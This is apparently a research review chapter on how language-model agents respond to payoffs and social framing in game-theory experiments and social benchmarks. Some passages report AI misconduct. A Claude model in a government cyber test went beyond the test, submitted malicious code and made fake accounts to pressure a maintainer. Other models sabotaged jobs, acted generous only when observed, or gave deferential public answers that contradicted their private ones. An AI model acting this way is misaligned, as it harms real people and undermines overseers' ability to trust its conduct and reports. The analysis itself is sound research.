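An experimenter can choose a norm under which loyalty scores well and cheating scores badly, but has to defend that choice. Many people would say that an agent should cooperate with strangers in the dilemma too. Under that stricter norm, the ideal agent has a context effect of zero, and a large friendship effect indicates favouritism. Language models can't settle such disputes. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had cooperated or refused to. The models largely agreed that it is good to cooperate with someone of good reputation, but they disagreed about cooperating with someone of bad reputation. An experimenter who includes a partner with a bad reputation therefore has to decide beforehand whether helping that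 partner counts as kindness or as a mistake.

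## How agents respond to incentives

An agent that competes for a meeting room with a rival it will never see again loses nothing by taking the whole afternoon. If it does this to the same colleague every week until she stops giving way, it may end up with fewer hours than if it had shared. Both choices are selfish, but only the second is a mistake given the agent's own goal. Experimenters often call both "defection" or "free-riding", so comparing each result with the best the agent could have done for itself in that game helps to tell them apart.

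### Bigger numbers, same game

Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the best choice. In the test by Han and colleagues, two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma framed as a police interrogation. The players had to keep their penalties low. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner received 10. Because the players knew that round ten was the last, backward induction implies that two purely selfish players would defect in every round, whatever the scale of the penalties.

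The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative at six of the ten scales. The last column gives the gap between each model's highest and lowest rates across all ten.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
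| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Each rate comes from 200 games. When the researchers shuffled the scale labels at random, gaps this large almost never appeared.

Qwen3 cooperated slightly less at larger scales, as would be expected of an agent whose reluctance to let down its partner stays the same as the stakes grow. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok mostly moved the other way. Grok cooperated 88% of the time at ten times the original penalties, 65% at a hundred times and 87% at a thousand times, a pattern that is hard to explain by any steady preference. People also react to the size of the stakes, but usually only modestly and in a common direction within a given game. The models moved in different directions, so averaging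 them hides much of the effect. The average curve varies by only 15 points, while the typical model varies by 25.

The scale of the penalties also changed how models responded to a simple instruction. Each player's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. For Gemini the difference was 46 percentage points, but at the larger scales it cooperated 22 points more when told it was cooperative. Qwen3 did the opposite of the instruction at every scale, cooperating 7% of the time as a cooperative player and 80% as a selfish one. Han and colleagues suspect that the interrogation story caused this, since a "cooperative" suspect may be one who cooperates with the police. That plausibly explains Qwen3's results, but not why the instruction's effect on Gemini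 reversed at the smallest scales.

A change in behaviour after a change in payoffs is weak evidence that an agent has weighed its incentives. An experimenter who doubles the reward for defecting should also run a version in which every payoff doubles. If cooperation falls by 20 points when only the reward for defecting doubles and by 15 when every payoff doubles, most of the drop probably comes from how the numbers look.

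An earlier study from the same group, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, combined a small version of the scaling test with a change that does affect incentives. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. In a public goods game with three players, the multiplier on the common pot was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so a player who put in 10 tokens got back about 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7. A selfish player in a single round keeps its tokens at all three multipliers, but an agent that cares somewhat about the others should give more as the multiplier rises. The study reports that cooperation was sensitive to incentives across its games and drifted towards defection near the end. GPT-4o's sensitivity can't be very general, since the unmodified model hardly reacted to changed payoffs in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. Defecting only near the end is also incomplete reasoning, since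 players who reasoned all the way back from the last round would defect from the first, although people rarely do that either.

### Known endings and visible choices

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* varied features of the incentive structure that matter more in practice. Groups of ten players, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player started with 10 tokens and decided each round what share of their wealth to put into a pot, which the experimenters tripled and divided equally. Groups were told either that there would be ten rounds or that the game would go on indefinitely. Players saw either what each of the others gave or only the group average. The researchers also replaced none, one or two of the ten players with programs that always gave everything. They ran 108 games in all.

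In the baseline condition, players typically began by giving about 55% of their wealth, and the share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Making contributions public stopped the decline, and so did adding one program that always gave. With two such programs, the other players' giving rose over time. The paper does not separately estimate the effect of knowing when the game would end.

The paper treats keeping one's tokens as the selfish optimum. That is true of a single round, but here the players carried their wealth forward, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose an agent puts in one more token. All ten players get 0.3 back, so the agent is down 0.7 and the other nine are up 2.7 between them. If they put 55% of their wealth into the next pot, the agent's share of their extra giving is

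0.3 × 0.55 × 2.7 ≈ 0.45.

The others' extra wealth has meanwhile grown to about 5.2 tokens, so the round after that returns

0.3 × 0.55 × 5.2 ≈ 0.86.

The agent has now recovered 1.31 tokens for the 0.7 it gave up, without anyone having to notice or reward its generosity. Even if the others' giving declines as it did in the baseline, an agent trying to maximize its tokens should give everything until round seven. The early decline in giving was therefore a failure by that goal, and it lost the players many tokens. Each player finishes with 590,490 tokens if everyone gives everything in every round, and with 10 if nobody gives anything.

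After the tenth round, the researchers moved each player to a single round with nine strangers and no programmed givers. Here a player does earn more by keeping its tokens. GPT-4.1 gave very little, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini gave generously. Having played alongside programmed givers made no difference on average, and the researchers conclude that the players had adapted to their earlier groups without adopting a norm of cooperation. GPT-4.1's choice is also what a player maximizing its own earnings would do with no later rounds to consider. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more if it came from a group with public contributions and two programmed givers. The researchers call this a "chameleon" effect, in which the model keeps up an appearance of generosity it learned while being observed. It could equally be a habit that carried over, and with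 only six games in that condition, I would not put much weight on either explanation.

### Thinking one round at a time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to become free-riders in their public goods game. Because the prompt gave the players no goal, free-riding is a failure by the models' own standard only if they were trying to earn points. A reasoning model may simply be better at finding the argument for defecting. If so, the important question is whether it can detect when that argument no longer applies.

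In *SODE*, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against the same partner, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and instructions to maximise its total score. In its written reasoning, the model let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate, and calculated that cooperating earns 3p while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting earns more whatever p is, so it defected. The calculation is correct for one round, but the model treated p as something its own moves could not affect, even though it would face the same partner again.

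They could affect it a great deal. The partners were four programs that cooperated with fixed probabilities depending on what both players had done in the previous round. The two generous programs always returned cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. The two extortionate ones cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worth the other player's while, and kept most of the gains. The probabilities given in the paper imply these average payoffs per round in a long game:

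| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly generous** | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| **Mildly generous** | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| **Mildly extortionate** | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| **Strongly extortionate** | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Except in the last round or so, steady cooperation is the best reply to all four, so judged by the goal in the prompt, defecting against a generous partner was a mistake.

The researchers then added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners rose and stayed high. The payoffs had not changed, so the model could evidently sustain cooperation but had been choosing moves for their single-round payoff. That short-term focus may also help explain why an immediate bonus for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues. The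 evidence for the reminder is limited, since the researchers tested it on only one reasoning model and on Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason at length and did not improve.

*SODE* measures success by how much more a model cooperates with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The gap was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, and 80 with the reminder. A distilled 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 33 points, while Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B had gaps of 2 and 7. Llama cooperated 12 points more with the extortionate partners. People tend to punish extortion, so a large gap makes a model resemble people, but it doesn't make the model score higher in the game. With or without the reminder, Qwen3-8B soon stopped cooperating with extortionate partners, which lost it points because these programs never change their strategy. A player that earned the most it could from all four partners would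 have a gap of about zero, the same as a model whose choices didn't depend on its partner.

Refusing to be exploited may still be a good policy among partners who can learn from it. But the reminder fixed a failure of calculation in only one half of the experiment. In the other half, the model kept doing something its instructions gave it no reason to do.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

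A designer can change the rules so that cooperation benefits agents sooner, instead of hoping that they will look further ahead. *CoopEval* benchmarks such mechanisms, including repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts.

A contract is the simplest to analyse. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma above agree that anyone who defects pays a fine of more than 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns less than 3, and defecting against a defector earns less than 0. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the promise to cooperate is no longer cheap talk.

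A mediator, which needs no fines, is a program that plays for anyone who hands over their move. If both players hand over their moves, it cooperates for both, and each gets 3 points. If only one does, it defects for that player, as a selfish player would have done anyway, and the player who refused gets at most 1. Handing over the move therefore never earns less than playing for oneself, so a selfish agent that understands the rules has good reason to do it. An agent that still refuses has made an error or is pursuing something other than points.

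Reputation is a less exact incentive, because its value depends on who will see it and what they will do. *SODE* tested it with single rounds against strangers. Each stranger had a public score between −5 and +5, based on how often it had recently cooperated. In half the prompts, *SODE* told the model that its choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents. In the other half, it told the model that the choice was anonymous.

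The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with strangers of high reputation than with those of low reputation, and the other models 37 points more. Having their own choices recorded raised cooperation by only 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the others. A selfish agent would show nearly the opposite pattern, because defecting in a single anonymous round pays more whatever the stranger has done before, and only the agent's own record could affect its later earnings. The models seem to have been rewarding good behaviour, or copying a familiar pattern in which good people are treated well, more than protecting their own future earnings.

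These results also complicate the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. When the prompt gave no information about the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the other models 20%. However, only 10 of the 1,010 trials used such a prompt, so the comparison is unreliable.

### One's own energy or everyone's

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, kept the payoff rules fixed and changed the goal in the prompt. Five small open models shared a simulated economy for 30 days. Generating text used energy, at a higher rate for larger models, and a model with none left shut down until another donated some. Models earned energy by answering exam questions, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and split the reward when several answered the same question correctly. In one condition, the prompt told every model to maximise its own energy,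 and in the other, the total energy of all five.

| Model | Gained per unit spent, own goal | Gained per unit spent, group goal | Actions spent donating, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma4-E4B** | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| **Nemotron-3-Nano-4B** | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

No model donated when given the selfish goal, but with the group goal, the smaller models donated freely, nearly always to the two largest, and sometimes shut down as a result. The donations kept Qwen3.5-9B running for about 10 days on average instead of 5.

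This apparent self-sacrifice probably harmed the common good as the prompt defined it. Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for every unit it spent. If another model gave it 100 units and it used them all, the group would get about 36 back and be 64 worse off. The smaller models acted on the goal of helping the group, but in a way that reduced the group's total units. Their behaviour is partly defensible, because the prompt also described staying active as a primary aim, and a model might have extended that aim to its neighbours.

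Hansen and colleagues also gave the models an easy way to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn from it. Only Qwen3-8B used it, four times in total and always with the selfish goal. Sabotage used up a day's action and earned nothing, so a model pursuing energy for itself had no reason to choose it, and the other models' avoidance of it doesn't show restraint. A fairer test of ill will would reward models for finishing ahead of the others.

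With five runs per condition and models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, the exact figures could easily change. It is much harder to attribute to chance that the models never donated under one goal and often did under the other. This difference is evidence that the models followed the goal they were given, which is different from responding to a change in incentives.

### Newer models in unfamiliar surroundings

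A model released in late 2026 was trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so its play in that game may reveal little about how it handles incentives it has to discover. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two games with hidden rules and uses them to test eight recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Five agents moved around a grid for up to 400 steps per trial. They played five trials with the same map and rules, could not talk to each other, and carried their own notes from one trial to the next. The prompt told each agent that only its own score counted.

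In the first game, agents eat apples that grow only while a shared river is clean. Cleaning the river benefits everyone but leaves the agent doing it less time to eat. The agents also have to work out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, from about 58 million possible sets of rules. In the second game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch can't recover once the agents have eaten all its apples.

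When all five agents used the same model, almost every model did better in the second trial of the river game than in the first. After that, fewer agents did most of the cleaning. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Groups of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in the later trials. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. More of its agents shared the cleaning, and their returns stayed high to the end.

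An agent that stops cleaning while four others continue probably gains, but when several copies of the same model reason this way, they all finish with fewer apples than they had been getting. Each free-rider may have responded well to what it saw in the previous trial, even though together they failed at the goal each of them had. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents may also have misread their situation. They saw only the apples they ate themselves, so they could easily credit a good trial to their own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible.

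Every group exhausted the orchard in the second game. Most stripped it early in every trial and did little better than a simple program that eats whatever it can reach. The Claude agents worked out that it was better to wait for apples to regrow, and kept their orchard going much longer. But from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that saving apples was pointless because the others would take them. The others were copies that had reached the same conclusion, so the belief was true partly because they all held it. As in the stag hunt, all the agents would have done better by holding back, but doing so alone was risky.

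The researchers then grouped five different models together. In the river game, Claude Opus 5.5 did more and more of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen nearly stopped. Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Claude's cleaning could be generous, or it could be a selfish best reply. If nobody else will clean, an agent that refuses gets no apples either, much as cooperating is the best reply to a known defector in the snowdrift game. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving Claude a partner that reliably cleans enough for everyone and seeing whether Claude still does a share.

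In the orchard, Claude stopped holding back apples. It wrote in one note that "Apples held back mostly go to others," and its earnings fell to the level of the rest. Its four partners ate everything in reach, so holding back no longer made sense for its own score. The same model therefore kept contributing where one agent's effort could save the shared resource, and stopped where it could not. The finding is tentative, with three runs per game, but it is what one would expect from an agent that responds to what its actions can achieve.

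## How agents respond to social context when incentives stay fixed

GPT-4, a model from 2023, treated a friend better than a business contact when the payoffs were the same and the two parties met only once. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, though it can explain why an agent stops saving apples once its neighbours eat everything in reach. Researchers still disagree about whether GPT-4's behaviour is a merit or a fault.

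### Friends and chief executives

In 2024 Lorè and Heydari published an experiment that crossed four games with five stories. The players were national leaders at a summit, chief executives at a business meeting, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, teammates who wanted the same promotion, or friends looking for a compromise. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played each combination 300 times, in a single round. *Same Game, Different Story* later estimated these cooperation rates from the published charts, first for the business meeting and then for the friends:

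| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| **Snowdrift** | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| **Stag hunt** | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| **Cooperating always pays** | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

Lorè and Heydari measured how much each game and each story helped predict the models' choices. The story mattered more for GPT-3.5, and the game mattered more for GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, Llama 2.

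The first and last rows of the table match the crossed design described earlier, with a business contact in place of the stranger. The same three measures, in percentage points, come out as follows:

| | Incentive effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 11 | 24 | −1 |
| **GPT-4** | 51 | 49 | 99 |
| **Llama 2** | 46 | 51 | 74 |

GPT-3.5 resembles a weak version of the story-follower. It refused to cooperate with friends 57% of the time even when cooperating would have earned it more points, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3. GPT-4 comes very close to the earlier example norm of always cooperating with friends and cooperating with others only when doing so earns more points.

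But GPT-4 may have relied little on game theory to succeed in the business story. The largest payoff, 10 points, is possible only by defecting in the first two games and by cooperating in the last two, so an agent that always chose the action that could earn 10 points would have behaved almost the same way. GPT-4 also tended to identify many different games as the prisoner's dilemma.

GPT-4's cooperation with friends is harder to explain by the payoffs, because the prompt told it to maximise its gains. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasons, GPT-4 replied that it cooperated because a single meeting left no chance to repair the friendship afterwards. But in the story, the friends were aiming for a compromise, and including that detail comes close to telling the model to cooperate.

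### A recalculation of old results

*Same Game, Different Story* (July 2026) contains no new trials. It uses Lorè and Heydari's rates, read as closely as possible off a chart. It reports that the friends story raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points over the business story, and that the models had an average robustness of 0.783. Both figures reflect a 30% reduction that the paper applied to every effect to test whether its conclusion would survive. Without that reduction, the average rise is 43.8 points, as in the table above, and the robustness score would be about 0.69.

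For each game, robustness compares the model's choices in the business story, b, with its choices in the friends story, s:

R = 1 − D(b, s) ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. R is 1 if the model cooperates equally often in both stories, and 0 if it always cooperates in one and never in the other. GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5 has the best overall score of the three models, 0.967 after the shrinkage, because it mostly defected whoever it was playing. The paper warns that a robust model is not necessarily good at strategy.

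### Roles against a payoff table

A prompt can also assign the agent a role that conflicts with its payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of a model act as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or whether to campaign. In 12 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for all four to take the environmentally harmful option. In the other 41, the equilibrium was for all four to take the green one. The researchers varied whether the prompt described each role's identity and motives, and whether it showed the payoffs for all 16 possible outcomes.

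When the prompt described the roles, the four models almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even though they were given the payoffs. The table shows how often they reached an equilibrium when the prompt left out those descriptions.

| Model | Harmful scenarios, payoffs hidden | Harmful scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
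| **Qwen2.5-7B** | About 0% | 65% | 96% | 53% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | About 0% | 90% | 96% | 17% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0% | 0% | 98% | 93% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 0% | 0% | 98% | 50% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the assigned identity overrides the incentives. The effect on the Qwen models is large, but the measure exaggerates how many agents ignored their payoffs, because the harmful equilibrium requires all four agents to take the harmful option. One activist who insists on campaigning can prevent it, even if the industrialist pollutes every time. The prompts without role descriptions also told the agents to act strategically, which may account for part of the effect.

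The green scenarios raise a further doubt, because showing Qwen2.5-32B the payoffs made it far less likely to reach the green outcome, even though the payoffs favoured it. If each agent independently chose its green option 64% of the time, all four would do so in only 17% of runs, so the individual agents may have done less badly than the table suggests. Even so, a model that was following the payoffs should have improved when it could see them. Seeing the payoff numbers may have prompted the model to act like a hard-nosed strategist without working out which choice they favoured.

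### Breaking a contract for profit

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave agents moral reasons to choose the option that paid less. Their test, MoralSim, uses repeated two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In one scenario, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, rival AI companies can train their models on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, rival makers of a household cleaner can choose a cheaper formula that harms the environment.

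In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two companies are competing for 100 new users in a month. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal leaves them with 30 each. Violating privacy therefore wins a company more users that month whatever its rival does.

The prompts set no explicit goal, and the opponent was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. The table gives average cooperation in a neutral version and across the three stories.

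| Model | Neutral | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 33% | 76% |
| **GPT-4o** | 20% | 68% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34% | 56% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 20% | 49% |
| **o3-mini** | 20% | 47% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 6% | 23% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 1% | 15% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 8% |

Every model shifted in the right direction, though some only barely. Most cooperated most often in the contract story and least often in the privacy story. For DeepSeek-R1, the contract story was one of the best predictors of its choices, while the privacy story did not predict them. This ranking is odd because breaking the contract hurts only a business partner, while violating privacy hurts users who have no say. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to the relationship between the players, who are partners in the contract story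 and competitors in the other two. An agent might also expect to be sued for breaking a contract, which would be a hidden incentive.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted most to its opponent. In the household-cleaner story, it behaved much worse when its rival always chose the harmful option. Returning bad treatment can be fair among people who owe each other something, but here Claude was responding to its rival and neglecting everyone else its own pollution would still harm.

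Backmann and colleagues also checked whether wording alone could have produced their results. They wrote three paraphrases of the prompts for two of the 32 set-ups and tested them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The paraphrases changed cooperation by an average of 1.8 percentage points, while the moral stories raised it by 48 points for GPT-4o and 15 for DeepSeek-R1.

### The same dilemma without its story

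In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead started with stories and then removed them. They turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, 490 of which are prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision.

Cobben and colleagues had two copies of the same model play prisoner's dilemmas. When the models were given only a story, both copies cooperated in 47% of games, averaged over 15 models. The rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When given only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time on average.

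That difference doesn't by itself show that the models are easily swayed, because a person might reasonably defect for points and cooperate over weapons. The weapons story mentions accidental escalation and moral costs, while a bare table of points leaves out everyone outside the game. But the comparison can't show whether the models were responding to the potential victims, the relationship between the players or the solemn tone, because removing the story removes all of these at once.

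In a third version, Cobben and colleagues kept the story and added the payoffs as numbers. The story already made clear which outcomes were better and worse for each side, and the numbers didn't change who would get hurt. Yet across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game with the same order of payoffs as snowdrift, the models chose the best outcome for both players 10.6 percentage points less often than with the story alone. The rate fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models whose rates fell seem to have been considerate partly because the situation didn't look like a game.

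Cobben and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options in games where the two players only had to make the same choice. Success fell 10.5 points from a baseline of 85%. List order is usually irrelevant, but it can be useful here because two players who can't communicate may sensibly both pick the first option if each assumes that the other sees the same list. Shuffling the options in a prisoner's dilemma would be a fairer test, because list order gives a player no reason to defect.

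### In public and off the record

Social position can also affect what an agent is willing to say. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model discussed a promotion, a political bill or the submission of a manuscript. One agent had a reason to disagree with the other but depended on it, for example as a junior researcher facing a senior one. In each of five rounds, the agents gave a public answer and a confidential one that the other would never see. The prompt didn't tell them to agree, persuade or win.

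The dependent agent took different sides in public and in private 2.8% of the time when the prompt gave no further details about the relationship. The rate rose to 39.9% when the prompt added a past favour or a future benefit that gave the agent a reason not to disagree openly. It was only 0.5% when the added details strengthened the agent's original position, so extra text about the relationship doesn't cause the inconsistency by itself. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted itself in over 90% of cases, GPT-5.4 in about 63%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9%.

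These results partly reflect incentives. A future grant that depends on the other person is effectively a payoff, and public and private settings differ in who can see the agent's conduct. But averaged over the ten models, reminders of a past tie produced more divergence (46%) than the prospect of a future benefit (34%). Calculation about the future therefore doesn't obviously explain the whole effect, although a past favour may also suggest that the relationship will continue.

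The agents' explanations also suggest a sense of obligation. In the promotion scenario, one wrote privately that it had sided with the committee in part to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. A sponsor's support is a good reason to disagree tactfully, but it has no bearing on whether the candidate deserves promotion. Similarly, the agent in the earlier budget example hides an error to please a proud manager.

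Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the private answers as the models' real beliefs, and their method doesn't depend on that assumption. However, the comparison misses agents that give in to pressure both publicly and privately, because their answers don't diverge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0% divergence under the prospect of future benefits could mean that it resisted the pressure or that it gave in completely. Telling which would require comparing its private answers with those it gave before the pressure was added.

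### Messages between agents

A partner's messages are part of an agent's social context. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games in six settings, including a social one and a team one. In half of the games, each agent sent its partner a one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their move between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated and earned more with messages.

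This may not reflect growing trust. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched its choice after every round in 92% of its runs, even in the game where cooperating always gives the higher payoff. An agent that made each choice independently, with a fixed chance p of cooperating, would switch at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. The model may simply have tended not to repeat its last answer, and the messages interrupted that pattern.

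The researchers then replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text and recalculated how likely each model was to switch. For Falcon 3 7B, the real message reduced expected switching by 4.4 points and the unrelated text reduced it by 4.8, so what the partner said seems to have made little difference. Qwen did respond to content, since the real message reduced its expected switching by 12.9 points and the unrelated text increased it by 8.2.

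Across 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five, all five in the social or team settings. But the steadiness measure counts a switch the same way whether an agent stops cooperating after a friend breaks a promise or is merely indecisive. These figures therefore can't show whether agents gave more weight to a friend's word than to a rival's.

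An agent can also understand a message and exploit it. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When Cobben and colleagues added messages before the choice, models told that the other driver would swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%.

### When the person affected is real

Whether an action will hurt a real person should matter in almost any setting. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it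 (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

One possible excuse is that the model didn't believe its targets were real, and so didn't knowingly choose to hurt anyone. It often reasoned that the people were simulated, which was true in the replay but had been false in July, and its justifications were invalid both times. The excuse is weak for the cases in which the model itself said that real people would suffer. It may have overlooked the harm while working and noticed it only when asked directly, but either way it failed to act on what it knew.

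### Sensitivity or suggestibility

A suggestible agent and a socially sensitive one may both cooperate when a prompt mentions a friend, but they differ in which changes they respond to. Suppose the rival for a meeting room is a firm called Friends & Partners. A suggestible agent might give way because of the name. A sensitive agent would bargain with the firm as usual, but would give way to an actual friend even if the prompt never used the word. Looking inside the model for a calculation about friendship wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two agents, because people also follow many norms by recognising a familiar pattern.

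A socially sensitive agent responds to relevant changes in social context and ignores irrelevant ones. Most of these experiments test only one of these abilities, so they can show that an agent lacks social sensitivity but not that it has it.

| Study | Relevant change | Irrelevant change | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lorè and Heydari** | Business contact or friend | None | Neither way |
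| **Manoranjan and Gaikwad** | Description of the agent's role | Role wording, mixed with relevant changes | Neither way |
| **Backmann and colleagues** | Contract, privacy or environment at stake | Paraphrases | Some support for sensitivity in two models |
| **Cobben and colleagues** | Whole story removed | Numbers added to the story | Suggestibility in several models |
| **Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues** | None that bears on the verdict | Past favours and future benefits | Suggestibility in the models that changed sides |
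| ***Cheap Talk*** | Partner's message | Unrelated text | Whether content matters, but not whether the response is right |
| **AISI's replay** | None, but the model itself said that real people would be harmed | None | A failure to act on a harm the model recognised |

*Same Game, Different Story* has no row because it adds no trials to Lorè and Heydari's. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven descriptions of each role and found more than two different outcomes per scenario on average. But some descriptions changed only a label, while others told the agent to put its payoffs first, so the average doesn't separate suggestibility to labels from obedience to instructions.

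Two of these verdicts rest on disputable judgements. One could argue that the GPT-5 models took the numbers added to a story as a sign that the experimenter wanted a strategic answer. They may well have, but a real defence ministry will also put numbers in its briefings, and the advice it gets on weapons should not change because of that. One could also argue that the agents that changed sides were showing the public deference that is normal for junior staff. The agents may have learned it from people, but the person who asked for a judgement on the candidate still got the wrong one.

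The best evidence for sensitivity comes from GPT-4o in MoralSim, where a moral story had a far larger effect than a paraphrase. This evidence is limited because the paraphrases covered only two set-ups and kept the morally loaded words. A model that had merely learned to avoid any option described as a violation would have shown the same pattern. A new version of Backmann and colleagues' contract story, in which the partners signed the same contract but it expired before the first round, could rule this out. The prompt would still contain all the language about truthful reporting, but a sensitive agent should cooperate less than it does under a valid contract. It should probably still cooperate more than in the neutral game, since partners expect some honesty from each other even without a contract.

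## What a high score on a social benchmark shows

An experiment that changes one feature of a situation can show what an agent responds to. Developers who want to compare models usually run a benchmark instead. They put each model through hundreds of social situations, grade how well it does in each, and average the grades. The average makes models easy to rank and train, but an agent can earn a good grade for how it treats a colleague because it responds to her, because it calculates well, or because it has learned what graders like.

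### Private goals and seven scores

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SOTOPIA, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues released in 2023. Two agents play characters, each with a background and a private goal. They alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, act or leave. An LLM judge then reads the conversation and scores each character on seven dimensions, listed here with the ranges used in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

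| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal |
| **Relationship** | −5 to 5 | Whether relationships or standing improved or suffered |
| **Knowledge** | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and relevant |
| **Believability** | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
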